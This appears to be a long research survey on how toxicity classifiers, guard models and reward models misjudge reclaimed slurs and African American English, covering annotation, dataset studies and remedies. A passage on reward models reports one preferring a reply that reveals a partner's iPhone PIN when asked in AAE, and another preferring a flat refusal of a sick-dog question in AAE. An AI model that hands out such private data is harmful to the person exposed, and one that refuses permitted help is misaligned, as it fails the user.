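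In *What Majority Labels Hide*, Bazaid and Zubiaga (2026) compared the same methods on 6,731 Arabic YouTube comments that native speakers had labelled for sexism. Soft labels brought the classifiers' predictions closer to the annotators' answers on disputed comments but moved them further away on unanimous ones. That trade-off looks better for reclaimed slurs, because annotators rarely agree on them. However, neither soft labels nor separate predictions for each annotator reliably identified which comments annotators would disagree on.

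For reclaimed slurs, it seems best to combine in-group annotators with soft labels and to ask for a separate answer for each supposed author. The post about the bar would then be labelled 0.33 if its author is gay and 1.00 if he is straight. Showing annotators the thread first, where possible, would also make them less likely to disagree merely because they lack context.

These labels can help only if the classifier also receives information about the author. Otherwise it has to give both versions of the post the same score. If the two kinds of author are equally common, training will push that score towards the average, 0.67, which is too high for one man and too low for the other.

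## Training a classifier without teaching it that a word or dialect is harmful

A classifier can learn the wrong rule even if annotators label every post correctly. Training favors any rule that reduces the classifier's errors, and if most of the training posts with the f-word are insults, flagging every post that contains the word reduces errors a great deal. The classifier may then flag a greeting between friends that uses the word.

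### How a word gets its weight

Suppose a training set contains 1,000 posts, and 200 of them contain the f-word.

| | Harmful | Harmless | Share harmful |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts with the word | 180 | 20 | 90% |
| Posts without the word | 120 | 680 | 15% |

The simplest trained classifier would check only for this word. It starts every post from the same number, adds a weight if the word occurs, and converts the total into a probability of harm. The weight that fits the table best is the difference between two log odds, where the odds are the number of harmful posts divided by the number of harmless ones:

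weight = ln(180 / 20) − ln(120 / 680) = 2.20 − (−1.73) = 3.93

Every post with the word now scores 0.90, and every other post scores 0.15. A real classifier uses many more clues, and friendly words can lower the score, but they have to offset the slur's large positive weight. If the phrase "my friends" had a weight of −1, a post with both the slur and the phrase would still score 0.77, above the 0.7 threshold that researchers have often used for Perspective.

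The rule seems to work during training, because flagging all 200 posts with the word causes only 20 errors. But on a forum for gay men, 60 of every 100 posts with the word might be friendly, and the rule would wrongly flag all 60.

A classifier can learn a weight for a feature of a dialect in much the same way. Speakers of AAE can leave out "is", as in "He funny". If researchers collect posts by searching for slurs, many of the AAE posts they find will contain the n-word, so the missing "is" and the label "harmful" will often occur together. Many training methods discourage large weights, which tends to spread the weight over features that occur together, so the classifier may give some of it to the missing "is" instead of all of it to the n-word. Annotators may also mark AAE posts as harmful when they contain no slur at all. In either case, the classifier gives "He funny" a higher harm score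 because "is" is missing.

### Identity words in Wikipedia comments

Dixon, Li and colleagues (2017), in *Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification*, found this problem in a classifier they were building at Jigsaw. They had trained it on 127,820 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, and early versions gave "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high toxicity score.

The word "gay" appeared in 3% of the toxic comments but only 0.5% of all comments. For "queer" the figures were 0.30% and 0.06%. In a test sample from the same source, 9.6% of comments were toxic. If that share also held for the training comments, roughly 58% of those containing "gay" were toxic (0.096 × 3 / 0.5), against about 6% of those containing "heterosexual". The training data had too few harmless comments about gay people for the classifier to learn that the word itself isn't toxic. *Counterfactual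 Fairness in Text Classification through Robustness* (Garg, Limtiaco and colleagues, 2019) similarly reports that toxicity classifiers predicted "Some people are gay" to be toxic but not "Some people are straight".

The effect of such a bias depends on how a website uses the scores. If it deletes high-scoring comments, users will find it harder to discuss anything involving the word "gay". Dixon and colleagues point out that if moderators read every comment before publication and start with the highest scores, harmless comments about gay people may even appear sooner than others.

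### Tweets in African American English

Two studies from 2019 looked for the same effect in tweets written in AAE. *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection* (Sap, Card and colleagues, 2019) used two sets of tweets that crowdworkers had labelled. The first, from 2017, has about 25,000 tweets, which its creators found by searching for words from an online database of hate speech. The second, from 2018, has about 100,000. The researchers trained a classifier on each set and counted its errors on tweets it had not seen.

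| Error | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged as offensive, though workers had not called it offensive (2017 set) | 46.3% | 9.0% |
| Flagged as abusive, though workers had not called it abusive (2018 set) | 26.0% | 4.5% |
| Let through, though workers had called it hateful or offensive (2017 set) | 1.1% | 7.9% |
| Let through, though workers had called it hateful, abusive or spam (2018 set) | 4.2% | 30.5% |

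A "white-aligned" tweet is worded like tweets from mostly white neighbourhoods. The classifiers were too strict with one group's tweets and too lenient with the other's.

Overall accuracy would have hidden this. The classifier trained on the 2017 set matched the workers' labels for 94.3% of AAE tweets and only 87.5% of white-aligned ones, so it seemed to work better for AAE speakers. Its accuracy on AAE tweets was high even though it flagged 46.3% of the inoffensive ones, because there were so few of them. Given the total error rate of 5.7%, inoffensive tweets made up at most about 12% of the AAE tweets (0.057 / 0.463). A classifier trained on this set therefore learns from AAE examples that are almost all labeled offensive.

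Davidson, Bhattacharya and Weber (2019), in *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets*, trained simpler classifiers on five sets of tweets, including both of those above. They ran the classifiers on samples from 1.1 million tweets by people who mostly write in AAE and 14.5 million by people who mostly write in white-aligned English. In nine of eleven comparisons, the classifier assigned a negative label such as "hate speech" or "sexism" significantly more often to the AAE tweets.

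They also repeated the test using only tweets that contained the n-word without its final "r". These are the results for the classifier trained on the 2017 set:

| Label | AAE tweets | White-aligned tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, all tweets | 4.9% | 1.9% |
| Offensive, all tweets | 17.3% | 6.5% |
| Hate speech, tweets with the n-word | 57.8% | 64.5% |
| Offensive, tweets with the n-word | 41.8% | 34.7% |

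Among tweets containing the n-word, the classifier labeled those in African American English as hate speech slightly less often, which is the right direction if the people who wrote them are more likely to be Black. But it gave one of its two negative labels to more than 99% of these tweets in either variety of English. A platform that removed tweets with either label would therefore have removed nearly the same tweets as one that filtered for the word itself.

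### Guessing a dialect from the words

Twitter does not record which dialect people write in, so both teams relied on a model by Su Lin Blodgett and colleagues. Blodgett's team trained it on about 60 million tweets, matching each tweet's location to census figures on residents' race and ethnicity. The model learned which words are typical of which neighbourhoods, and it uses this to estimate how much of a tweet's language belongs to each racial or ethnic group. Sap and colleagues counted a tweet as AAE if the estimate was above 80%. Davidson and colleagues averaged the estimates over all of a person's tweets, which excludes many people who switch between AAE and other English.

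This method can exaggerate the bias. The n-word without its final "r" was fifteen times as common in the AAE tweets as in the white-aligned ones, so the dialect model may partly identify AAE by the same word that makes a classifier flag a tweet. Comparing only tweets that contain the word reduces this problem, but other words could cause the same problem.

Dialect is also an imperfect sign of race, since many Black Americans rarely or never write in AAE and some people who do are not Black. Sap and colleagues therefore ran their classifiers on tweets by people who had reported their race in a survey, 374 of them African American. On average, the classifier trained on the 2017 set gave tweets by Black authors a 20.0% probability of being offensive, against 13.5% for tweets by white authors. The gap was larger when tweets were grouped by inferred dialect, at 38.7% against 18.5%.

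Nobody had labelled these further tweets, or the tweets on which Davidson's team ran its classifiers, for harm, so some of the difference could be real. Sap's team assumed that the average tweet is no more toxic in one dialect than in another, which seems reasonable but could be wrong. The false positive rates in the first table do not depend on this assumption, but they do depend on the crowdworkers' labels. If the workers wrongly marked many harmless AAE tweets as offensive, the true rates were even higher.

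### Dialect without slurs, and slurs without dialect

Dialect bias and the misreading of reclaimed slurs are different problems, though the n-word is the best-known example of both. Sap's team reported Perspective scores from 2019 that show the difference. "Wussup, [n-word]!" scored 90%, against 7% for "What's up, bro!". "I saw his ass yesterday", which in AAE just means "I saw him yesterday", scored 95%, against 6% for the plainer version. The second AAE sentence contains no slur, so a rule that allowed reclaimed slurs would not help its author.

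Judging by Davidson's figures, most of the extra flags are of this second kind. The classifier trained on the 2017 set gave a negative label to about 22% of AAE tweets and 8% of white-aligned ones, a difference of 14 percentage points. The n-word without its final "r" appeared in 2.25% of the AAE tweets and 0.15% of the others, and the b-word in 1.7% and 0.5%. Even if the classifier flagged every tweet with either word, they could account for only about 3 of the 14 points. Other swear words probably account for part of the rest. *Examining Racial Bias in an Online Abuse Corpus with Structural Topic Modeling* (Davidson and Bhattacharya, 2020) also found that some topics were both disproportionately common in AAE tweets and disproportionately labelled abusive, so a classifier can penalise AAE speakers for what they talk about as well as how they talk.

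A gay man can use a reclaimed slur in standard English, as in "The [slur]s are out tonight." Removing all dialect bias from a classifier would not make it less likely to flag that sentence. Someone writing in African American English (AAE) can also use a slur for gay men with contempt, so a classifier should not excuse a slur merely because the sentence around it is in AAE.

The two problems also need different solutions. Neither AAE grammar nor the word "gay" is evidence of harm, so a classifier should ideally give them no weight. But many uses of a slur are derogatory, and a classifier that ignores the word will miss some of them, particularly when the rest of the post is short or bland.

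Classifiers can also score friendly rudeness as toxic. *Fighting Hate Speech, Silencing Drag Queens?* (Dias Oliva, Antonialli and Gomes, 2021) used Perspective to score tweets by prominent drag queens in the United States. A significant number of the drag queens' accounts scored as more toxic than those of white nationalists. The researchers attribute this to mock impoliteness, the playful insults that LGBTQ people exchange partly to cope with hostility from others. Some of these insults contain reclaimed slurs, but many use only ordinary rude words.

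A platform that filtered posts by these scores to protect drag queens from white nationalists could delete more posts by the drag queens than by the white nationalists. Perspective may still have done its own task correctly, because it measures rudeness, and a white nationalist can call for expelling a whole group in polite sentences.

### Newer classifiers, guard models and reward models

Most of the classifiers in these studies are old. Newer tests cover queer slang, languages other than English and the models that developers use to train chat assistants.

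Veloso and colleagues tested two classifiers on SLAyiNG, their dataset of queer slang. Its public version contains 3,405 sentences from film and television subtitles, Reddit and podcasts. Annotators judged all of them harmless, so every flag is a false positive. With a threshold of 0.5, a Dolma project classifier that AI developers use to filter training text flagged 7.81% of the sentences, or about 266. A version of HateBERT that is good at detecting implicit hate speech flagged 31.16%, or about 1,061.

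Sentences with reclaimed slurs scored highest, but some with other slang, such as "throw shade" and "drag family", scored just as high. Much of this slang comes from Black and Latine drag performers, so a classifier might flag their posts for dialect, slang and reclaimed slurs. If developers use the Dolma classifier to filter training text, its mistakes will also leave the resulting language model with fewer examples of how queer people talk to each other.

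These rates do not show that the Dolma classifier is better than HateBERT, because a classifier that never flagged anything would score a perfect 0% on SLAyiNG while missing all abuse. The public dataset also leaves out 121 sentences that seemed to come from in-group authors but that annotators could not confidently call harmless. These are probably among the hardest cases, so both classifiers might do worse on queer slang as a whole.

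Sabadin, Harding and Kingston (2026) give a similar warning in *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical*. They tested five open systems, from a keyword list to two current multilingual guard models, on hateful and harmless texts in eleven languages. In 51 of the 55 combinations of system and language, the system was worse than an individual native speaker at telling the two kinds of text apart. The more capable systems did better in nine languages but stayed close to chance in Arabic and in Hindi written with the Latin alphabet. If researchers reported only false positives, a system could look fairest in the language where it performs worst, because a system that recognises little in a language may also flag little.

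These results compare whole languages, so they do not settle whether guard models penalise AAE, but they make it hard to assume that the problem went away as models improved. There is also little reason for confidence in commercial services, because Perspective's scores for the n-word closely matched the scores that Chance and colleagues' annotators would have wanted for outsiders.

The evidence on dialect is more direct for reward models, which score possible replies from a chat assistant. Developers train the assistant to produce replies that score highly. Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025), in *Rejected Dialects*, tested 17 reward models on 1,843 prompts, each with one good reply and one bad one. They then used a set of rules to rewrite the prompts and replies in AAE and tested the models again. All 17 ranked the good reply first less often in AAE. The average drop was 4 percentage points,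 and the drop was statistically significant for 12 of the models.

Some of the errors were dangerous. One model preferred a refusal when a user asked for a partner's iPhone PIN in standard English, but preferred the reply that gave the number when the prompt was "What my partner iPhone PIN?" Other errors made the assistant less helpful. When a user asked where to have a sick dog put down, another model preferred a sympathetic answer if the question was in standard English and a flat refusal if it was in African American English (AAE).

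The models also gave AAE texts lower scores in general, but that result is less certain. The effect was strong for texts that the rules had rewritten. On 2,365 pairs in which people had written both versions, six models scored the standard English higher, nine scored the AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. In an earlier study, AAE speakers checked some of the rewriting rules and rated the results as faithful in meaning but only moderately natural, so the lower scores may partly reflect unnatural wording. The drop in accuracy could have the same cause, but if it also occurs with sentences that AAE writers produce themselves, it would harm them whatever the cause.

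It is also unclear whether a reward model should favour replies in AAE. Mire's team cites a study in which AAE speakers found a chatbot that used AAE less trustworthy than one that used standard English. Understanding questions in AAE as well as those in standard English is a much less controversial goal.

### Adding harmless examples

The most obvious remedy is to add the harmless examples that the training set lacks. Dixon and colleagues looked for identity words that were unusually common in toxic comments, then added 4,620 harmless passages from Wikipedia articles, each containing at least one of those words. They added enough that texts containing each word were toxic only as often as texts in the whole dataset. They did this separately for short and long comments because short comments were more often toxic.

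They measured the effect on 77,000 test sentences, made by filling templates such as "I am <identity>" and "I hate all <identity>" with different identity words. The differences between the words' false positive rates shrank by 29% in total, and the differences between their false negative rates by 16%. Adding 4,620 random passages from Wikipedia instead made the false positive rates slightly more uneven, so the improvement did not come just from having more data.

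On ordinary comments, the chance that the classifier would score a random toxic comment above a random harmless one fell only from 0.960 to 0.959. The improvement for words like "gay" was well worth that small loss, although most of the unevenness remained.

This would be much harder to repeat with a slur. Wikipedia articles contain plenty of harmless sentences with the word "gay", but hardly any in which friends greet each other with the f-word. Even with enough examples, balancing the data alone would not solve the problem. In the invented training set above, 30% of all posts are harmful. Adding 400 friendly posts with the f-word would bring the share for that word down to 30% as well (180 of 600). A classifier that uses only the word would then score all 600 posts 0.30. With a threshold of 0.5, it would miss the 180 insults instead of wrongly flagging the friendly posts. The extra examples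 help only to the extent that the classifier can find other differences between the friendly posts and the insults.

### Changing the labels

If annotators misjudge AAE, correcting their labels should help more than adding data. Sap and colleagues asked Amazon Mechanical Turk workers to rate 1,351 tweets. One group saw only the tweet, a second also saw its likely dialect, and a third was encouraged to think about the author's likely race. For AAE tweets, workers who saw only the tweet said it could offend someone in 42.5% of their answers, compared with 33.1% for those who also saw the dialect and 30.1% for those encouraged to think about race. Workers encouraged to think about race also found the tweets less offensive to themselves, but seeing the dialect made no significant difference to that rating.

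This requires only an extra line in the instructions. About three quarters of the workers were white, so it may also help where a company cannot recruit enough AAE speakers. But some workers may have changed their answers only to avoid seeming prejudiced, and the experiment does not show how many of the changes were corrections. An AAE tweet that used a slur derogatorily might also have received a milder rating.

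Better-informed annotators don't fully solve the problem either. Feminist and anti-racist activists labelled one of the five datasets in Davidson's study, and the classifier trained on it still classified AAE tweets as sexist about twice as often as white-aligned ones (2.3% against 1.2%). Changing who labels the posts may make only a modest difference to the classifier, as with the model that Suvarna and colleagues trained on in-group labels.

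### Hiding the word or the dialect

Designers can also try to stop the classifier from using a feature. The simplest method, blindness, is one of three that Garg and colleagues tested. It hides from the classifier which identity word a text contains, so "Some people are gay" and "Some people are straight" must receive the same score.

Training a classifier to treat words as interchangeable works badly for slurs. The classifier should treat "gay" and "straight" that way in most sentences, but if it can't distinguish a slur from its neutral counterpart, it will miss the contempt that the slur can add.

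Adversarial training hides a feature less directly. Designers train a second model, the adversary, to guess the dialect of each post from the classifier's internal calculations. They then adjust the classifier so that it labels harm correctly while making the adversary guess badly:

total penalty = penalty for wrong harm labels − λ × penalty for wrong dialect guesses

The designer chooses λ. If it is 0, the classifier can use the dialect freely. As λ grows, training pushes the classifier harder to discard any information that reveals the dialect, even if this makes its harm labels less accurate. The method normally needs training posts with known dialects or authors, but Dixon and colleagues mention a 2017 version by Beutel and colleagues that needs only a small number of these posts.

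Ignoring dialect is right for a sentence like "He funny" but could backfire for the n-word. AAE around the word makes it more likely that the author is Black and that the use is friendly, and Davidson's classifier did label such tweets as hate speech slightly less often. Training with an adversary would remove that small advantage. To address both problems, a designer would have to stop the classifier from treating AAE as evidence of harm while still letting it use AAE as evidence that a slur is friendly. The penalty above does not distinguish between these two uses.

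### Training on reclaimed uses

The remaining option is to collect reclaimed uses and train on them directly, and a 2021 test by Röttger and colleagues gives some reason to expect this to work. The four classifiers tested recognised only about 18% to 40% of harmless reclaimed slurs as harmless, with the two commercial services doing worst, but all four handled harmless swearing, such as "That's a great fucking idea", almost perfectly. Sabadin and colleagues, who discuss the test, suggest that the classifiers had seen many examples of harmless swearing and few of reclaimed slurs. If that is right, classifiers can learn that a word has two uses, provided that the training data includes both.

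According to *ReCLAIM Project* (Cuccarini, Draetta and colleagues, 2024), Zsisku and colleagues built the first hate speech dataset devoted to reclaimed slurs, the Reclaimed Hate Speech Dataset, in 2024 and used it to train an existing classifier further. This approach has an advantage over balancing with Wikipedia articles, because the new examples come from the kind of writing that the classifier gets wrong. As with the invented training set, though, if the friendly posts contain few clues beyond the slur itself, the classifier may become more lenient with everyone who uses it. A fair test therefore has to count missed insults as well as false positives.

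Veloso and colleagues tried something similar with a small language model, OLMo-1B. Further training on SLAyiNG made it better at predicting queer slang and less likely to favour stereotypes about queer people. This is encouraging, but OLMo-1B is not a harm classifier, and a model can get better at predicting slang without getting better at detecting abuse.

Finding enough examples of reclaimed slurs is slow work in any language. Cuccarini's team searched a collection of 6,000 Italian tweets about LGBT+ people and selected 1,742 that contained words from a list of slurs and related terms. Three annotators found only 168 reclaimed uses among them. The feminine form of one Italian slur for gay men appeared in 67 of the 217 tweets on which the annotators disagreed, probably because it began as a reclaimed word. The form of a word can be a useful clue, both in this case and in that of the n-word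 without its final "r", but a classifier will miss the clue if the dataset contains only the older form.

More training examples will help most with posts that resemble them, such as posts that mention Pride, a drag show or the author's boyfriend. They will not help with "The [slur]s are out tonight" on its own, because friends and strangers post the same words.

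## Giving the classifier information about the speaker

If a classifier cannot distinguish the friend from the stranger by the text of "The [slur]s are out tonight", developers can give it information about the poster. They can state the poster's group, add the poster's profile to the post, or have another model guess whether the poster belongs to the group the slur targets. Researchers have tried all three, and the gains were much smaller than one would expect from most theories of slurs.

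### Stating the author's group

Dorn, Morstatter and colleagues (2024), in *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias*, ran the most direct test. They began with 3 million tweets by about 3,000 people whose profiles give non-binary pronouns. They took the tweets that Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier, scored as highly toxic and looked for slurs that their writers seemed to use without contempt. They replaced each of these slurs with a blank, which gave them 109 templates, and filled the blanks with eight words in turn: "queer", the f-word, a slur for lesbians and five words for people who do not conform to gender norms.

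The coworker sentence comes from the resulting dataset, QueerReclaimLex. The original tweet read "Dear GOD I wish I had another queer coworker".

Swapping the words isolates the effect of each slur, but it produces sentences that people may never have posted. The dataset is also harder than an ordinary sample because the researchers picked tweets that one classifier had already scored as toxic.

Six transgender and non-binary annotators judged the sentences, with two annotators per sentence. They judged each sentence once assuming the author belonged to the group the slur targets and once assuming the author did not. They rated 15.5% of the sentences harmful when they assumed an in-group author and 82.4% when they assumed an out-group author.

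That gap is far wider than the one Chance and colleagues found with a similar pair of questions (32% and 56%), and the instructions probably explain part of it. The definition of harm listed nine kinds of conduct, such as using a slur pejoratively or stereotyping a minority, that counted only if an outsider did them. Only two kinds, causing reasonable fear of injury and defending an oppressive system, counted for everyone. An annotator who followed this definition strictly could hardly mark a gay man's sneer at a gay colleague as harmful.

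The annotators still judged some uses by in-group authors harmful. They did so most often when the author applied the slur to someone else or to a group, and never when the author was recalling a time someone had used it. They were more lenient with outsiders who quoted, discussed or objected to a slur. They also found outsiders harder to judge, agreeing on 69.5% of the sentences, compared with 83% for in-group authors. The researchers dropped 88 sentences that one annotator called harmful and the other harmless, so the tests below leave out some of the hardest cases.

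Dorn and colleagues tested five models. Perspective and Detoxify received only the text. Three language models, GPT-3.5, LLaMA 2 and Mistral, received the definition of harm and the text in three kinds of prompt:

- **Text only.** The prompt gave no information about the author.
- **Author stated.** It added a sentence such as "An ingroup member wrote the following post."
- **Worked examples.** It also included four sample posts, each with its author's group, a harm score and the reasoning behind the score.

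The table gives F1 scores with "harmful" as the positive label. The last row, calculated from the annotators' rates, is the score a program would get by flagging every post.

| | In-group, text only | In-group, author stated | In-group, worked examples | Out-group, text only | Out-group, author stated | Out-group, worked examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.30 | 0.39 | 0.47 | 0.72 | 0.81 | 0.66 |
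| LLaMA 2 | 0.31 | 0.30 | 0.53 | 0.65 | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Mistral | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.32 | 0.61 |
| Flag every post | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.90 |

Telling the models that a post's author belonged to the group helped GPT-3.5 a little and the other two not at all. Worked examples helped much more, at least for GPT-3.5 and LLaMA 2. Given the text alone, LLaMA 2 flagged about 70% of the harmless in-group posts. Stating the author's group did not lower that figure, but worked examples reduced it to about 20%. These false positive rates are rough estimates calculated from the precision, the recall and the 15.5% of sentences that were harmful.

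GPT-3.5 improved partly by labeling fewer posts as harmful, whoever wrote them. It caught 53% of the harmful posts by outsiders when the prompt included worked examples, compared with 80% when the prompt only stated the author's group. LLaMA 2 did not have this problem. Every prompt with worked examples also stated the author's group, so the experiment cannot show how much of the gain came from information about the author and how much from having examples of any kind.

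Flagging every out-group post would score higher on those posts than any of the models did, as the last row shows, because annotators called 82.4% of them harmful. With equal numbers of in-group and out-group posts, a rule that flags every out-group post and allows every in-group post would also beat LLaMA 2 with worked examples, even though the model had the text as well as the author's group. The rule would have an F1 of about 0.83 over the whole set, and the model would have about 0.75.

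### When the text gives the author away

Some sentences themselves contain a cue to the author's identity. One author jokes that [slur]s are not all programmers and that "some of us are actually really dumb", where "us" places the author in the group. For 464 sentences, both annotators thought the text clearly implied an in-group author. No model scored above 0.24 on these with any prompt, and Dorn and colleagues conclude that the models handle such posts worst.

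That conclusion is too harsh. The recall figures are consistent with only 15 of the 464 posts being harmful, and when so few posts are harmful, even a modest number of false positives sharply lowers precision, and therefore F1. LLaMA 2 with worked examples caught 11 of the 15 and wrongly flagged about 68 of the other 449. That 15% false positive rate is too high for a platform, but it is no worse than the same model's rate on the whole dataset.

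The models' reliance on the choice of slur is a better sign of a problem. When they had only the text, which of the eight words filled the blank predicted at least 19% of the variation in each language model's scores, compared with at most 5% for the annotators. The models' figures fell as the prompts gave them more context, which is some evidence that the context helped.

All three language models are now several generations old, so these scores are out of date. The closest recent audit, by Chance and Chang, tests a different remedy, which is adding definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt. It treats as correct the labels that annotators gave when assuming an in-group author, but its prompts never state who the author is. It therefore cannot show whether newer models make better use of a stated identity.

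### Adding the author's profile

Real posts do not come with a statement of the author's group, but platforms do have user profiles. A 2026 competition called MultiPRIDE tested whether these profiles help. *MultiPRIDE at EVALITA 2026* (Ferrando, Draetta and colleagues, 2026) describes the data and results. Nineteen teams built systems to decide whether an LGBTQ-related term in a post was reclaimed. The 4,983 posts were in three languages, and the Italian and Spanish ones included the authors' profile texts where these existed.

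| | Italian | Spanish | English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 1,811 | 1,461 | 1,711 |
| Labelled reclaimed | 346 (19%) | 221 (15%) | 147 (9%) |
| Agreement (Krippendorff's alpha) | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.16 |
| Best macro F1, text only | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.64 |
| Best macro F1, with profiles | 0.90 | 0.74 | No profiles |

Macro F1 is the average of the F1 with "reclaimed" as the positive label and the F1 with "not reclaimed" as the positive label. Five native speakers labelled each post, and the majority decided its final label.

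The "not reclaimed" category includes insults, but also harmless posts such as news about trans rights and friendly messages from outsiders. In *UniBO-FICLIT at MultiPRIDE*, Casazza (2026) finds one Italian post difficult to classify without knowing whether its author belongs to the group the slur targets. The post reads, roughly, "Are you afraid you can no longer beat and insult '[slur]s'???" A platform hardly needs to know who wrote it, since it attacks homophobes either way. A platform using a system that did well in this competition would therefore still need another system to detect harm.

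The average also overstates how well the English systems recognized reclaimed posts. The best of them scored 0.93 on posts that were not reclaimed and 0.35 on those that were. It found 22 of the 59 reclaimed posts in the test set and wrongly labelled 45 others as reclaimed. Annotator agreement of 0.16 suggests the labels were unreliable. *SaFe Tweets at MultiPRIDE* (Visconti and Manzi, 2026) compares two English posts that quote the f-word to complain about people who use it against gay people, and annotators labelled only one of them reclaimed.

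Twenty-four systems, including two from the organisers, ran both with and without profiles. Adding profiles lowered the macro F1 of 15 and raised that of nine. The largest gain was 0.034, and the largest loss was 0.155. The results surprised the organisers, because information about authors had helped a great deal in an earlier competition on detecting political stance.

Even the gains were small. The organisers' Italian baseline system found 110 of the 139 reclaimed posts when given profiles and 95 without them. But with profiles it also mislabelled 15 other posts as reclaimed, up from seven, so profiles corrected a net seven posts out of 725.

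The pattern was the same with a more capable language model. *AVAHI at MultiPRIDE* (Alcántara, Garcia-Vazquez et al., 2026) used Claude 4.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from Anthropic, with a map of reclaimed terms and similar posts retrieved from the training data. The system won in English. The abstract reports a 14% relative improvement from adding profiles in Italian, but the official macro F1 rose only from 0.790 to 0.803. In Spanish, adding profiles lowered it from 0.712 to 0.701.

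### "Music lover", "Madrid"

Most profiles don't show whether the author belongs to the group. Le Pollotec, Apostol and Truică (2026), in *NetGuardAI at MultiPRIDE*, blame profile phrases such as "Music lover" and "Madrid" for the drop in their Spanish system's performance. From the text alone, the system found 64 of the 88 reclaimed posts but also mislabelled 125 others as reclaimed. With profiles, it almost stopped using the "reclaimed" label and found only three, so its F1 for that label fell from 0.462 to 0.065.

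The small training set helps explain this. The Spanish training data contained only 133 reclaimed posts, and the system had to learn from them which of the thousands of words in people's profiles were relevant. With so few examples, it can pick up accidental patterns and miss many real ones. For example, a city that happens to appear in several profiles from one class can look as informative as a pride flag.

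One team had trained its own small language model on text with few emojis. According to Ferrando and colleagues, 34.3% of the profiles contained at least one character that this model could process only as raw bytes, compared with 9.9% of the tweets. People often state their identity in a profile with a flag emoji, so the model was probably weakest on the most useful part of the profile.

Visconti and Manzi put the profile next to the tweet and trained the same three models as before. Their Italian system found 75 of the 139 reclaimed posts, down from 103, and its macro F1 fell from 0.89 to 0.82. They suspect the extra text introduced noise because nothing in the system was designed to pick out the useful part.

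Profiles may also repeat what the post already contains. Le Pollotec and colleagues found that reclaimed Italian tweets often include first-person words such as "io" and "sono" ("I" and "I am"). If a man writes "I am a [slur] and proud of it", a rainbow flag in his profile adds little. Profiles would help most with posts that contain no such cue, but people who write these posts may not put one in their profiles either. *AIWizards at MULTIPRIDE* (Tedeschini and Fasulo, 2026) quotes a Spanish tweet whose author woke up "more [slur] than every other day". Annotators labelled it reclaimed, but the profile gives the author's occupation, architect, and a town in Colombia.

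Knowing that an author belongs to the targeted group does not settle whether a slur is reclaimed. One Italian author in Visconti and Manzi's examples writes that he is proud to be gay and does not mind the word "gay", but that he takes offence at a list of slurs, which he spells out. He clearly belongs to the group and is clearly not reclaiming the words, but the system labelled his post reclaimed. It also missed a reclaimed use in a post that begins by saying the matter is not so much about "us [slur]s", where "us" shows that the author belongs to the group.

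Information about authors may still be useful, since the annotators in Dorn's study changed their minds about most posts when they imagined a different author. MultiPRIDE mainly shows that a few hundred examples are too few to teach a model to find that information in a profile.

### A spelling that gives away the answer

The Italian scores were so much higher partly because a classifier could label some Italian posts correctly from a single word. Some LGBTQ Italians swap two letters in a common slur for gay men, and Casazza describes one of the resulting spellings as a marker of pride in the community. Three forms of this altered word occurred 61 times in the test posts, always in posts labelled reclaimed. The word "trans", which is not a slur, occurred 456 times, and only five of these were in reclaimed posts.

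A list of three spellings could therefore have found up to 61 of the 139 reclaimed Italian posts without a mistake. The slur's normal masculine spelling was a much less reliable sign of reclamation, with 43 uses in reclaimed posts and 105 in others. English has no spelling that marks reclaimed posts so clearly. The full form of the f-word occurred in 48 reclaimed posts and 422 others, and Visconti and Manzi found that the six most frequent words in reclaimed English posts were also the six most frequent in the rest.

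The altered spelling is an identity cue, and a classifier can reasonably use it as long as only members of the group write the word that way, but anyone can copy it. A macro F1 of 0.90 that depends on the spelling is weak evidence that a classifier would recognise a reclaimed use of the ordinary form. Casazza's system also missed several altered spellings, probably because the software broke the unfamiliar words into fragments that were rare in its training data.

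The way the organisers collected posts may have created further shortcuts. After searching for LGBTQ-related terms, they kept posts that also contained words such as "pride" or "rainbow", to find more reclaimed uses. They warn that a system trained on these posts may learn to look for such words. It could then fail on a post like "The [slur]s are out tonight", which contains none of them.

### Guessing who belongs to the group

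Instead of hoping that a classifier would pick the right words out of a profile, Tedeschini and Fasulo built a separate model of likely community membership. They did this in three steps:

1. They gave a large language model, DeepSeek-V3.2, each tweet with its author's profile and asked whether the author belonged to the LGBT community. It answered yes for 40% of the Italian authors and 41% of the Spanish ones.
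2. They trained a smaller model, the user encoder, to reproduce these answers. It matched them 75% of the time in Italian and 79% in Spanish.
3. They combined the user encoder with a text encoder that they had trained to recognise reclaimed use. Each encoder turns a post and profile into a long list of numbers, and the system mixes the two lists.

For each position in the lists, the mixture is

combined value = g × text value + (1 − g) × user value

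where g lies between 0 and 1. The system calculates g afresh for every post, so it can rely on the text when an insult is plain and on the author when the text is ambiguous.

The idea is sensible, but it did not improve the results. In the team's own tests, the combined system had a macro F1 of 0.88 in Italian and 0.64 in Spanish, compared with 0.90 and 0.67 for a single model that read the post and profile together. Neither difference was statistically significant. In the official Italian test, the combined system's better run scored 0.86, below the organisers' baseline of 0.90.

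One likely reason is that DeepSeek's answers added little new information. Its input included the tweet as well as the profile, so it could have guessed that a user was gay because the tweet contained a reclaimed slur. The user encoder would then partly have learned to recognise reclaimed slurs, which the text encoder was already doing. Nobody asked the people who wrote the tweets whether the guesses were right, so the 75% match rate measures agreement with DeepSeek, not accuracy about those people.

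In one alarming error, the system applied the "reclaimed" label to a tweet wishing for the coronavirus to clean up a "rainbow" crowd of "[slur]s and lesbians". Tedeschini and Fasulo cannot say exactly why, but they suspect that information about a tweet's author may sometimes outweigh plainly hostile text. A platform that used such a score to excuse slurs would want a rule against excusing any post that wishes for people's deaths, whatever the evidence about its author.

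### How sure does the classifier have to be?

A guess about the author need not be certain to be useful. Let p be the chance that the author belongs to the group. With the rates from Dorn's annotators, the chance that a post is harmful is

0.155 × p + 0.824 × (1 − p)

The probability that the post is harmful falls below one half once p, the probability that its author belongs to the group the slur targets, passes about 48%. A classifier that flags posts more likely to be harmful than not should therefore let a post through if its author is about as likely as not to be a member. The cut-off of one half assumes that deleting a greeting is as bad as missing an insult, and a platform may well disagree.

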